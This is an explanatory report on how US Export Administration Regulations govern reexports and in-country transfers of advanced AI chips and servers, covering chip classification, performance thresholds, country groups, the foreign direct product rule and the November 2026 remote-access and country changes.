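# Reexport and in-country transfer rules for AI chips under US export regulations

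## What the US export regulations are and which AI chips they control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the federal rules for exporting most commercial and "dual-use" goods from the United States. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. The regulations are in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022, the regulations have restricted sales of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), at first to China and later to many other places.

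The restrictions still apply to a chip after its first sale. They cover reexport, which means shipping a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer, which means a change in the item's end use or end user within one foreign country. For example, a data center owner in Malaysia who bought servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer may need the US government's permission to sell them to another company in Malaysia, even if the owner has never dealt with an American company.

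### BIS, its statute and the license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One of its chip rules, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), summarizes Congress's instructions to control items that could serve military programs threatening the United States or its allies, spread weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons, or undermine US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. The Act also calls for "full consideration" of the economic impact before the government uses export controls, and for continuing evaluation of how the controls affect American technological leadership.

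AI chips came under the Act because they can train military AI systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, tied the new controls to China's defense modernization and its policy of "military-civil fusion". One commenter objected that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls would barely affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that this may be true of some weapons, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons depend on advanced chips. Because the same data center chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system, the controls are based on computing power, and a buyer cannot avoid them by showing that a chip was designed for civilian use.

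BIS has made most of its chip policy through interim final rules, which take effect immediately or within weeks while the public can still comment. In 2023 it argued that giving six months' notice of the 2022 controls would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. As a result of this approach, the rules change often and are hard to follow. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but then rewrote the main chip entry to simplify the calculation.

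A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise prohibit. A company applies for it, and BIS can attach conditions. Most goods leave the United States without one. Whether a transaction needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR that lets a transaction go ahead without an individual license if it meets certain conditions. BIS reviews license applications under a stated policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review with no presumption.

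### How a chip gets its classification number

The Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Commerce Control List, a catalog of physical goods, software and technology in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical equipment and components, and the remaining digits for the particular entry. A first digit of 4 means computers, and a 5 means telecommunications and information security. A D in place of the A means software, and an E means technology, such as design know-how. An item that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list is classified as EAR99.

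Sellers usually classify their own products. On request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will issue a classification and advise whether a transaction needs a license or is likely to get one. A classification does not determine whether the item falls under the EAR, and the advice does not bind BIS to grant a license later.

The most important entry for AI chips is 3A090. It covers graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors, neural processors, programmable logic chips and custom accelerators if they pass certain performance thresholds. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker chips that a developer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to these processors.

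Most buyers purchase servers rather than individual chips. These fall under 4A090, which in its original wording, reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), covers computers, electronic assemblies and components containing chips that 3A090 controls. A single controlled chip is enough to bring a computer under the entry. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt computers with only one such chip if it had not been put there to evade a license. BIS refused because sellers could then get around the chip control by building the chip into something larger. The entry applies to general-purpose computers, so BIS would not classify a network router or a DNA sequencing machine under it.

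Many servers already had another classification, often under the entries for encryption products because they encrypt data. In October 2023, BIS therefore added a .z paragraph to nine existing entries (3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, 5D002 and 5D992) for items that fit the existing entry and also reach the chip thresholds. An AI server that encrypts data may be classified as 5A002.z, so searching its paperwork only for "3A090" or "4A090" would miss it. Here, "controlled AI chip" means a chip under 3A090, or a computer or assembly containing one, whether it is classified under 4A090 or a related .z entry.

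A factory that makes chips to someone else's design may not have the accurate performance figures needed to classify them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that designers could understate a chip's performance, or have another company package it later into a more powerful product. Since January 2025, certain advanced logic chips are presumed to fall under 3A090.a when a contract chipmaker or packaging company exports them, unless the company can overcome that presumption. BIS based the test on things a factory can check, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, and on lists of approved designers and packagers.

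### Total processing performance and performance density

The thresholds in 3A090 rest on two numbers. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

"MacTOPS" is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and training a neural network consists largely of repeating this operation. The 2 in the formula is there because data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. A data sheet figure in TOPS or teraflops (trillions of operations per second) therefore usually includes the 2 already and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length, the size of the numbers being multiplied.

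Two further instructions prevent selective use of the figures on a chip's data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. The figure must also be for "dense" calculation, which excludes the speed-up that some chips get by skipping zeros.

The second number relates that power to the size of the silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimeters.

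The applicable die area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern processes use. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the following limits in October 2023, and its summary of the November 2026 changes lists no new ones.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
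| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 SXM, the version made for data center servers, lists 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit tensor calculations with sparsity, a mode that skips zeros. The dense rate, without sparsity, is half that, about 989. Multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,824. The 8-bit mode gives practically the same TPP because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, which is enough by itself to place the chip under 3A090.a. The chip would also meet the second test, since its die measures 814 square millimeters, giving a performance density of about 19.4.

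Performance density determines how a chip is classified when TPP alone does not. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on an 800-square-millimeter die has a density of 2.5 and falls outside both tiers. The same TPP on a 300-square-millimeter die gives a density of about 6.7, which puts the chip in the top tier. BIS added this test because buyers could otherwise purchase a larger number of small data center chips and combine them to match the performance of restricted ones.

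Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as consumer chips, are entirely outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, they fall under 3A090.a like any other chip, though a license exception may be available.

All of these figures describe a single chip, so ten thousand weak processors in one building are not a 3A090 item, however much they can compute together. BIS first used TPP to measure the capacity of a whole data center in November 2026, as part of a separate control on use.

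### Country groups and ultimate parents

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups with numbered subgroups, and the chip rules refer to these groups. The lists are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A holds members of the multilateral export control regimes and countries eligible for an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. Subgroup A:5 consists mostly of close US allies, and A:6 countries have narrower eligibility for the exception. Group D holds countries of concern, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes.

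Country Group D:5 includes China, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is not included, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "Macau or Country Group D:5".

A country can belong to several groups at once. In a single rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela into D:1 and added it to D:2, D:3 and D:4. This overlap is why the formula BIS adopted for chips in October 2023 covers destinations in D:1, D:4 or D:5 only if they are not also in A:5 or A:6. Membership also changes, so anyone working from an old list could apply the wrong rule. In February 2026, BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 but left it in D:1, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

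By 2023 BIS had seen credible reports of Chinese companies getting around location-based controls by buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The chip rules therefore also depend on where a company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, are headquartered. This report calls this the headquarters rule. Suppose a cloud provider in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which belongs to a group based in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen group is the ultimate parent, so the provider needs a license for controlled AI chips wherever it operates.

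### The rules by date

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued the first AI chip controls, which applied only to China. The test for controlled chips included a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with TPP and performance density and extended the license requirement to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. On 15 January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license for top-tier chips worldwide, and a day later it published the presumption for contract chipmakers. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. The older controls stayed in force. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to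 License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and in May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the older controls still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published and effective on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, extended license requirements to five more countries and added a control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 or Macau. Following an executive order on terminology, it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules use "AI", but an "advanced SI semiconductor" is the same kind of chip as before.

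## When a resale or move abroad still falls under US law

A company abroad that wants to sell or move an AI server first has to check that the server is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and that the planned transaction counts as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Both tests are in part 734 of the regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A transaction that meets both tests does not necessarily need a license. In § 734.2, BIS warns against confusing "subject to the EAR" with a license requirement, which comes only from other parts of the regulations. A bank in Germany could run servers that are subject to the EAR for ten years and then scrap them without asking BIS for permission.

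An item can be subject to the EAR because of where it was made, the US parts inside it, or the US technology used to make it.

### Chips made in the United States

All US-origin items are subject to the EAR "wherever located". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) tells foreign resellers that this remains true however many times an item is sold, reexported or transferred. The EAR therefore applies to a chip's fourth owner as it does to the first, even if the fourth has never signed anything with an American company.

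The guidance equates US origin with production in the United States, so a chip designed by a US company is not necessarily of US origin. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes many of them in Taiwan. Those chips are foreign-made, and the EAR can apply to them only on another basis. A chip whose silicon is made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan is hard to classify under the guidance. This should rarely matter, because the rule on US technology would normally cover such a chip anyway.

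Anything physically in the United States is also subject to the EAR, including goods in a foreign trade zone and goods in transit between foreign countries. If a Taiwanese server travels to Mexico through a cargo hub in Alaska, its departure from Alaska counts as an export.

### Foreign-made products with US parts

A product made abroad can be subject to the EAR because of the US parts inside it, if those parts make up more than a small share of its value. This is the de minimis test, and for most products it comes down to one fraction:

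US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made product.

"Controlled" content means parts that would need a US license if someone sent them separately to the same destination. For most destinations, the product is subject to the EAR if its share of controlled content is above 25%. For Country Groups E:1 and E:2, the EAR's lists for state sponsors of terrorism and unilateral embargoes, the limit is 10%.

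Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds a server worth $400,000 that contains $60,000 of US-made parts. If all of those parts would need a license for the destination, the US share is 15%. Under this test, the server is subject to the EAR if it is going to an E:1 country, where the limit is 10%, but not if it is going to most other countries, where the limit is 25%. If none of the parts would need a license for the destination, the US share is zero. The manufacturer has to do this calculation itself and repeat it for each destination country.

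Only US-origin parts count toward the share in the de minimis test. Eight AI processors made in Taiwan may account for most of a server's value but add nothing to that share, so the test would miss many of the machines that matter most to BIS.

Some products have no de minimis allowance. For example, there is none for a foreign-made computer that exceeds a set performance level, contains US-origin chips classified under 3A001, and is going to a "Computer Tier 3" country, a category the EAR use for high-performance computers. Products containing US-origin encryption components must also meet separate conditions, which is relevant to servers classified under 5A002. The November 2026 rule also removed the allowance for certain data center uses.

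### Chips made abroad with US technology

The route that covers most foreign-made AI chips is the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, in § 734.9(h). A "direct product" is, roughly, the immediate result of using a particular technology or piece of software. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under this rule if it meets three conditions:

1. It falls under 3A090, 4A090 or one of seven related .z entries for hardware, or it is technology for producing or developing 3A090 or 4A090 items.
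2. It is the direct product of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR. Alternatively, it comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of certain US-origin technology or software, or a "major component" of the plant is.
3. Someone has knowledge that it is going to any location worldwide, or into a part, computer or piece of equipment that is going to any location worldwide and is not classified as EAR99.

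The second condition is easy to meet. A "major component" of a plant is any equipment essential to production, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says includes testing equipment, so a single machine on a Taiwanese production line can be enough. In its January 2025 rule for contract chipmakers, BIS wrote that producing chips on advanced manufacturing processes requires US technology, software and tools. If that is right, practically every chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090 meets the condition, wherever it is made.

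The third condition now excludes almost nothing. In October 2022 the rule targeted chips going to China. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, and the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide jurisdiction while removing most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster points out. The worldwide license requirement was among the parts removed. A Taiwanese-made H100 delivered to a German company is subject to the EAR from the start, so the German company has to consider the EAR when it later sells the chip to a buyer in Vietnam.

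This rule matters more than the other two routes because of how chips are typically supplied. For example, TSMC makes a processor in Taiwan, and a manufacturer in Malaysia builds it into a server and ships the server to a data center in Thailand. Neither shipment touches the United States, and neither company needs to be American. The shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is still a reexport of the chip. The term is misleading because a reexport doesn't require an earlier export. BIS also uses the term "exports from abroad" in its guidance for foreign companies.

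Some of BIS's rules for chipmaking equipment cover a machine simply because it contains a chip from a plant that uses US technology, but section 734.9(h) has no such clause for servers. The Malaysian manufacturer should therefore check whether its finished server meets the technology condition in its own right. If only the chip inside was produced using US technology, the manufacturer could argue that the server does not meet the condition. Shipping without a license on that basis would be risky, because the manufacturer's own test equipment may count as a major component of its plant, and because the chip can be subject to the EAR due to its planned use in a computer.

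Buyers often cannot trace the technology in a product, so they may ask their supplier to certify in writing that the product would be subject to the EAR under one of these rules. BIS publishes an optional model certificate, which it does not consider a substitute for other checks. BIS can also notify a company that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. A company that has not been notified still has to determine for itself whether the item is.

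### The presumption for foundries and packagers

Section 734.9(h) applies only to items with certain classifications. If a factory accepts a false performance figure from its customer, the chip may ship with paperwork that wrongly classifies it as outside the rule, and later buyers may rely on that paperwork. In January 2025, BIS tried to solve this problem by presuming that certain advanced logic chips leaving a contract chipmaker (a foundry) or a packaging company fall under 3A090.a.

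The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used a warning sign that required foundries, from October 2023, to look more closely at any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. Contracts could prevent a foundry from examining a customer's design file, and even with the file, the chip's performance could be hard to work out.

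The foundry must presume that the chip is designed or marketed for data centers, in addition to the presumption about its performance. This prevents a customer from avoiding control by describing a product below 4,800 TPP as a consumer chip.

The January 2025 rule provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek.
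- An approved packaging company attests to the approximate number of transistors in the finished product. The first list of packagers had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung and Amkor.
- The designer is "authorized". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS.

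Authorized status was meant to be temporary, covering designers until they were approved. After 13 April 2026, a designer would have needed to apply for the approved list to keep that status, and would have lost it 180 days after applying. Days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed it. The November 2026 rule then reduced the options for designers in places where AI chips need a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of a designer's ultimate parent company can also determine which options remain.

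The presumption applies to foundries and packagers. Later owners of the chip, such as distributors and data center owners, have to classify the product in the ordinary way, using the performance figures in 3A090.

### What counts as an export, reexport or in-country transfer

The present definitions date from a rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised its vocabulary to bring it closer to the State Department's arms regulations. BIS's summary of the November 2026 changes mentions no revision to them. For physical goods such as chips and servers, they are short:

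- An export (§ 734.13) is an actual shipment out of the United States, in any manner.
- A reexport (§ 734.14) is an actual shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, in any manner.
- An in-country transfer (§ 734.16) is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

Exports and reexports require movement across a border, but an in-country transfer requires only a new user or a new use. None of the three definitions depends on a sale, a price or a change of legal title.

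The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not always defined an in-country transfer this way. It was already trying to clarify the word "transfer" in *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008). Its guidance for foreign companies still describes an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release "from one person to another person" within one foreign country. That wording would leave out an owner who puts its own servers to a new use, which § 734.16 covers, and would include a delivery to a warehouse company that never uses the servers, which § 734.16 does not clearly cover. The regulation carries more legal weight than the guidance, so a company that relied on the guidance alone could miss a regulated change of use.

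Section 734.18 lists activities that are not exports, reexports or transfers, but few of them apply to moving chips. Shipping a server from Texas to Puerto Rico or Guam is not an export, because both are US territories. Launching an AI chip into space from Florida is not an export either, although shipping it to a launch site in another country would be. Most of the remaining exclusions concern software and technology, which have their own rules. Under those rules, showing controlled chip designs to a foreign engineer can count as an export or reexport to the engineer's country.

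### How the definitions apply to common transactions

The table assumes the server is subject to the EAR. A "yes" means the transaction is a regulated event, which may or may not require a license.

| Transaction | Regulated event? |
|---|---|
| Sale and shipment from Malaysia to Vietnam | Yes, a reexport |
| Shipment from Taiwan to China through Singapore | Yes, a reexport to China |
| Owner moves the server to its own site in another country | Yes, a reexport |
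| Owner moves the server to its own site in the same country | No, if the user and use stay the same |
| Sale to a new user in the same country | Yes, an in-country transfer |
| New legal owner, same user and use, server stays in its rack | Probably not |
| Purchase of the company that owns the server | Unclear |
| Lease that gives a new user in the same country possession of the server | Almost certainly, an in-country transfer |
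| Rental of computing power over the internet | Traditionally no; now yes in some cases |
| Same owner, new use | Yes, an in-country transfer, but the threshold is unclear |

**Shipments across a border** are the clearest cases. When a Malaysian company sells a server to a buyer in Vietnam, the reexport takes place when the server leaves for Vietnam, not when the parties sign the contract. A shipment can be a reexport even if nothing is sold. A company with data centers in Singapore and in Johor, just across a narrow strait in southern Malaysia, makes a reexport every time it sends one of its own servers from one to the other. The same company can move a server several hundred kilometers within Malaysia, from Johor to Penang, without making a reexport or an in-country transfer, as long as it keeps using the server for the same purpose.

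The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* treats a shipment that passes through an intermediate country as a reexport to its final destination. If a Taiwanese seller sends servers to a freight forwarder in Singapore for onward delivery to China, the shipment is a reexport to China. If the seller instead believes that the servers will stay in Singapore and the buyer later sends them to China, the buyer has made a second reexport, and the seller's responsibility for it depends largely on what the seller knew.

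Companies are more likely to overlook US export rules when a sale takes place within one foreign country, because no customs form or freight document prompts them to check. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Export Enforcement Update* (2026) describes a penalty that BIS announced in January 2026 over sales within China. Exyte China, part of an engineering group that builds chip factories, knew that the end user was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties for whom a license is required. The goods were EAR99 items, the lowest level of control, and BIS attributed the violations to weak controls on local purchasing and deliveries by distributors. The case shows that BIS will penalize a sale within a foreign country even when the goods are ordinary, though it did not involve AI chips. The law firm remarks that companies rarely screen domestic customers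 as thoroughly as foreign ones.

The definition of an in-country transfer is harder to apply when a distributor is involved. Under the EAR, an end user is the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, which excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. If the original exporter shipped a server for a named hospital and the distributor delivers it to that hospital, the end user has not changed. If the distributor bought the server for stock, there was no earlier end user, and § 734.16 does not make clear whether the later delivery is an in-country transfer. Treating each delivery out of stock as a transfer is the safer reading, since the server first gets an end user at that point.

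**A new owner for a server that stays in place.** Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia sells its servers to a leasing company and immediately leases them back, as companies sometimes do to raise money. The legal owner changes, but the cloud company runs the same machines for the same customers, so on the wording of § 734.16 there has been no in-country transfer. The EAR's treatment of spacecraft supports this reading. For spacecraft alone, §§ 734.13 and 734.14 count certain transfers of registration, control or ownership as exports or reexports. BIS would not have needed a special provision for spacecraft if a change of title were enough for every item.

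The result is different if the buyer starts using the servers, even if they stay in the same rack and the buyer is in another country. If a company in Singapore buys working servers in Malaysia and runs its own software on them, there is no reexport because no server has crossed a border. But there is an in-country transfer, because the servers have a new end user inside Malaysia.

Buying a company can have the same commercial result as buying its servers, but a different legal one. When a buyer purchases only the servers, they pass to a new company, which normally becomes their end user. If it buys the company's shares instead, the same company still owns and uses the servers, and only its shareholders change. Covington's *US Trade Controls Considerations During M&A and Transactional Due Diligence* (2015), a guide for companies making acquisitions, describes the controls as covering movements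 from one foreign country, end user or end use to another, and a share purchase does not obviously involve any such movement.

The opposing argument is that the new parent may direct how the company uses the servers, so the real end user has changed. This argument is stronger for AI chips than for most goods, because the headquarters rule already takes into account the operating company's ultimate parent. If a share purchase were never a transfer, a Chinese group could obtain a data center full of controlled chips by buying the Malaysian company that owns it. But the headquarters rule determines who needs a license for an export, reexport or transfer, and it does not make a change of shareholders one of these. The narrower reading fits the words of § 734.16 better. A careful buyer would still ask BIS for an advisory opinion and watch for any change in how the company uses the servers after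 the purchase.

Even if the purchase is not an export, reexport or transfer, later dealings with the supplier can be. Under § 734.19, a software key that allows someone to use hardware, or renews an existing right to use it, has the same classification as the hardware. If the hardware would need a license, so does the key. In BIS's example, a user is added to the Entity List after receiving the equipment, and the new license requirement applies to later shipments of hardware and keys. A data center with a new Chinese parent might therefore keep its servers without any new transfer but need a license for its next software key.

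**Leased servers.** If a company leases a server to a customer who installs it in the customer's own building in the same country, the end user changes because the customer receives and uses the machine, even though the lessor still owns it. If the customer's building is in another country, delivering the server is a reexport, and so is returning it when the lease ends.

Cloud computing has traditionally been treated differently, because the customer uses a machine that stays with the provider. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, traces this position to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. Under that position, a data center in Malaysia could rent computing power to a company in a country where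 the chips themselves would have needed a license.

The November 2026 rule changed this for data centers. If a data center that already has its chips starts providing large amounts of computing power to companies covered by the headquarters rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license from its owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer". Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if the party holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Wiley reads the rule as substantially narrowing the 2009 position without fully overturning it. Renting a few processors to a university in Brazil, for example, is still not a transfer under that position.

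Lawyers and BIS disagree more about what the law was before November 2026. In the new rule, BIS made several statements about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". The 2009 and 2014 opinions are an obvious basis for contesting them, since they gave data center owners reason to think that remote access fell outside the EAR. BIS could point to the words "end use" in § 734.16 and argue that a machine's use changes when it starts training models for a different customer. But BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and an extension would have been unnecessary if the existing controls had already covered every such case.

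**A new use by the same owner.** A change of end use is enough for an in-country transfer, even if the server never moves and nobody else uses it. A hospital group that buys servers to analyze medical scans and then switches them to weapons research has changed their end use. It is less clear whether a switch from scans to scheduling, or from one language model to another, also counts. Section 734.16 sets no minimum for how much the use must change, so read literally it could cover any change of purpose. In most cases this has no consequence, because the new use requires no license. A change is worth examining closely when the EAR restrict the new use, as they do for certain military uses or data center services for companies with parents in D:5.

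### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

Critics object that the United States has no business regulating the sale of a Taiwanese-made server by one Malaysian company to another, since the sale takes place abroad and neither company is American. *Out of Control*, an article in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, makes a version of this objection to the foreign direct product rule. It credits the narrow use of the rule between 1959 and 2019 with preserving US credibility. It warns that the broader versions since then may lead other countries to retaliate, make foreign companies hesitate to rely on American products and technology, and damage the US reputation abroad. The article does not expect legal challenges to the rule to succeed. It argues mainly that the policy has reached the point of diminishing returns, and notes that a US administration could narrow the rule again.

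The United States holds that jurisdiction follows the item rather than the nationality of its owner. The Export Control Reform Act directs BIS to control certain items under US jurisdiction, and BIS defines that jurisdiction by US origin, US content and US technology. On this theory, a Malaysian company that chooses to sell its neighbor goods that depend on US technology accepts the conditions attached to them. The Act also authorizes the Commerce Department to work abroad, including by investigating, demanding information and checking on goods after delivery. In § 734.11, BIS commits to act with due care in other countries and to respect their laws "to the extent possible".

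This argument is stronger for some chips than for others. A chip made in Arizona has an obvious connection to the United States, but the connection is much weaker for a chip that is subject to the EAR because a Taiwanese factory tested it on a machine built with American technology, and the buyer may have no way of discovering it. Although § 734.9(h) applies worldwide, many sales that fall under US jurisdiction need no license. The owner still has to keep checking whether one is required, because the answer can change with a new buyer or a new BIS rule.

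Under § 734.12, complying with another country's law does not excuse a violation of the EAR, and vice versa. A company facing contradictory orders from two governments could therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put pressure on a company without relying on foreign courts, by denying it the right to receive US exports. This would be a serious threat to a data center operator that needs new American-designed chips every few years. In the November 2026 rule, BIS extended similar pressure to governments. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export control system. These measures may persuade some governments to police resales themselves, but they also make the retaliation that *Out of Control* warns about more likely.

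## When the destination or the buyer's headquarters requires a license

Since 19 November 2026, a company planning a reexport or in-country transfer has had to check the chip's destination country, the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent, and the US government's lists of restricted parties to find out whether it needs a license. A requirement under any one of these checks means that it does. For example, a sale to a company in Germany passes the country check but still needs a license if a group in Shanghai owns the buyer. A separate control on remote access to computing power can also require a license because of a data center's customers.

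### The destination

Under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, a seller needs a license to send a controlled AI chip to a country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or to transfer one within such a country, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. A Japanese dealer shipping an H100 server to Cambodia needs a license because Cambodia is in D:1. The dealer would not need one under this rule to ship to Israel, which is in D:4 but also in A:6.

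The AI Diffusion Rule replaced this test with a worldwide license requirement for top-tier chips. The government's online copy of the section, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, still contained that requirement in June 2026, although BIS was enforcing only part of it. Someone who read only the regulation would have concluded that one German company needed a license to sell a server to another. The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, restored the earlier test.

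The check depends only on where the chip is going. A Malaysian company that sells used servers to a Japanese buyer needs no license on these grounds, even though Malaysia is now a controlled destination. But if the Japanese buyer sends back a faulty server, that shipment is a reexport to Malaysia and needs a license unless an exception applies.

In the June 2026 text, the test was narrower for high-bandwidth memory, classified under 3A090.c, which needed a license only for Macau and the D:5 countries.

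In July 2026, BIS moved the **United Arab Emirates (UAE)** out of D:4 and into A:5. This would ordinarily have ended the license requirement for the weaker tier of chips and BIS's enforcement of the requirement for the top tier. But the rule that made the move, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), kept the requirement for both tiers, with an exemption that applies only if BIS has approved both the ultimate consignee and every end user. The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, as opposed to a freight forwarder or other intermediary.

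CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, an unofficial copy of the approved list from August 2026, includes UAE government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and BIS wrote that the two would have to apply to keep their status if they had not become US companies by then. Microsoft would need a license to sell used servers to a Dubai bank that was not on the list, even though it could have bought the same servers without one.

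For top-tier chips, the UAE license requirement depended on the worldwide requirement that BIS has since removed, and BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention the UAE. BIS is unlikely to have meant to keep the requirement for weaker chips while dropping it for the strongest. A seller should therefore assume that both tiers still need a license for the UAE unless the current text of § 742.6 clearly shows otherwise.

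### The five added countries

The November 2026 rule extended the license requirement to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to transfers within those countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also includes a conditional 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way when it took effect.

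It is less clear whether the requirement covers the weaker tier of chips, 3A090.b. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to "advanced SI items" in general but says it made the change in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1). In the June 2026 text, paragraph (A) covered only the top tier and paragraph (B) covered the weaker one, but BIS may have rearranged the paragraphs when it removed the worldwide requirement. A dealer in 3A090.b chips should check the amended paragraph before shipping them to Malaysia without a license.

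BIS describes the requirement for the five countries as based on destination, and its summary does not extend the requirement to companies from those countries operating elsewhere. A Singaporean bank would not need a license under this requirement to buy AI servers for its Frankfurt office, but a Chinese bank in Frankfurt would need one because the headquarters rule covers companies headquartered in D:5 countries.

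The five-country requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, so a Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company is excluded through its parent. The seller must also meet certain reporting requirements.

Companies from allied countries do not qualify for the exclusion. A Japanese carmaker that wants an AI server for its factory in Thailand needs a license, while an American carmaker buying the same server for its own Thai factory does not. The exclusion also applies to each transaction separately. If the American carmaker later sells its server to a Thai company with no US parent, that sale needs a license.

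Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering US-headquartered "ultimate consignees or end users". The "or" makes the exclusion's scope unclear when the consignee and the end user are different companies. Suppose an American company's subsidiary in Malaysia receives servers, configures them and delivers them to a Malaysian telecom operator. Read literally, the exclusion might cover the shipment to the subsidiary as consignee. But if the subsidiary is only an intermediary, it is not the ultimate consignee, and if it is the ultimate consignee, the delivery to the operator may be an in-country transfer that needs its own license. BIS avoided this problem in its UAE rule by requiring approval of the consignee and all end users. A careful seller in the five countries would likewise use the exclusion only if the consignee and all end users are US-headquartered.

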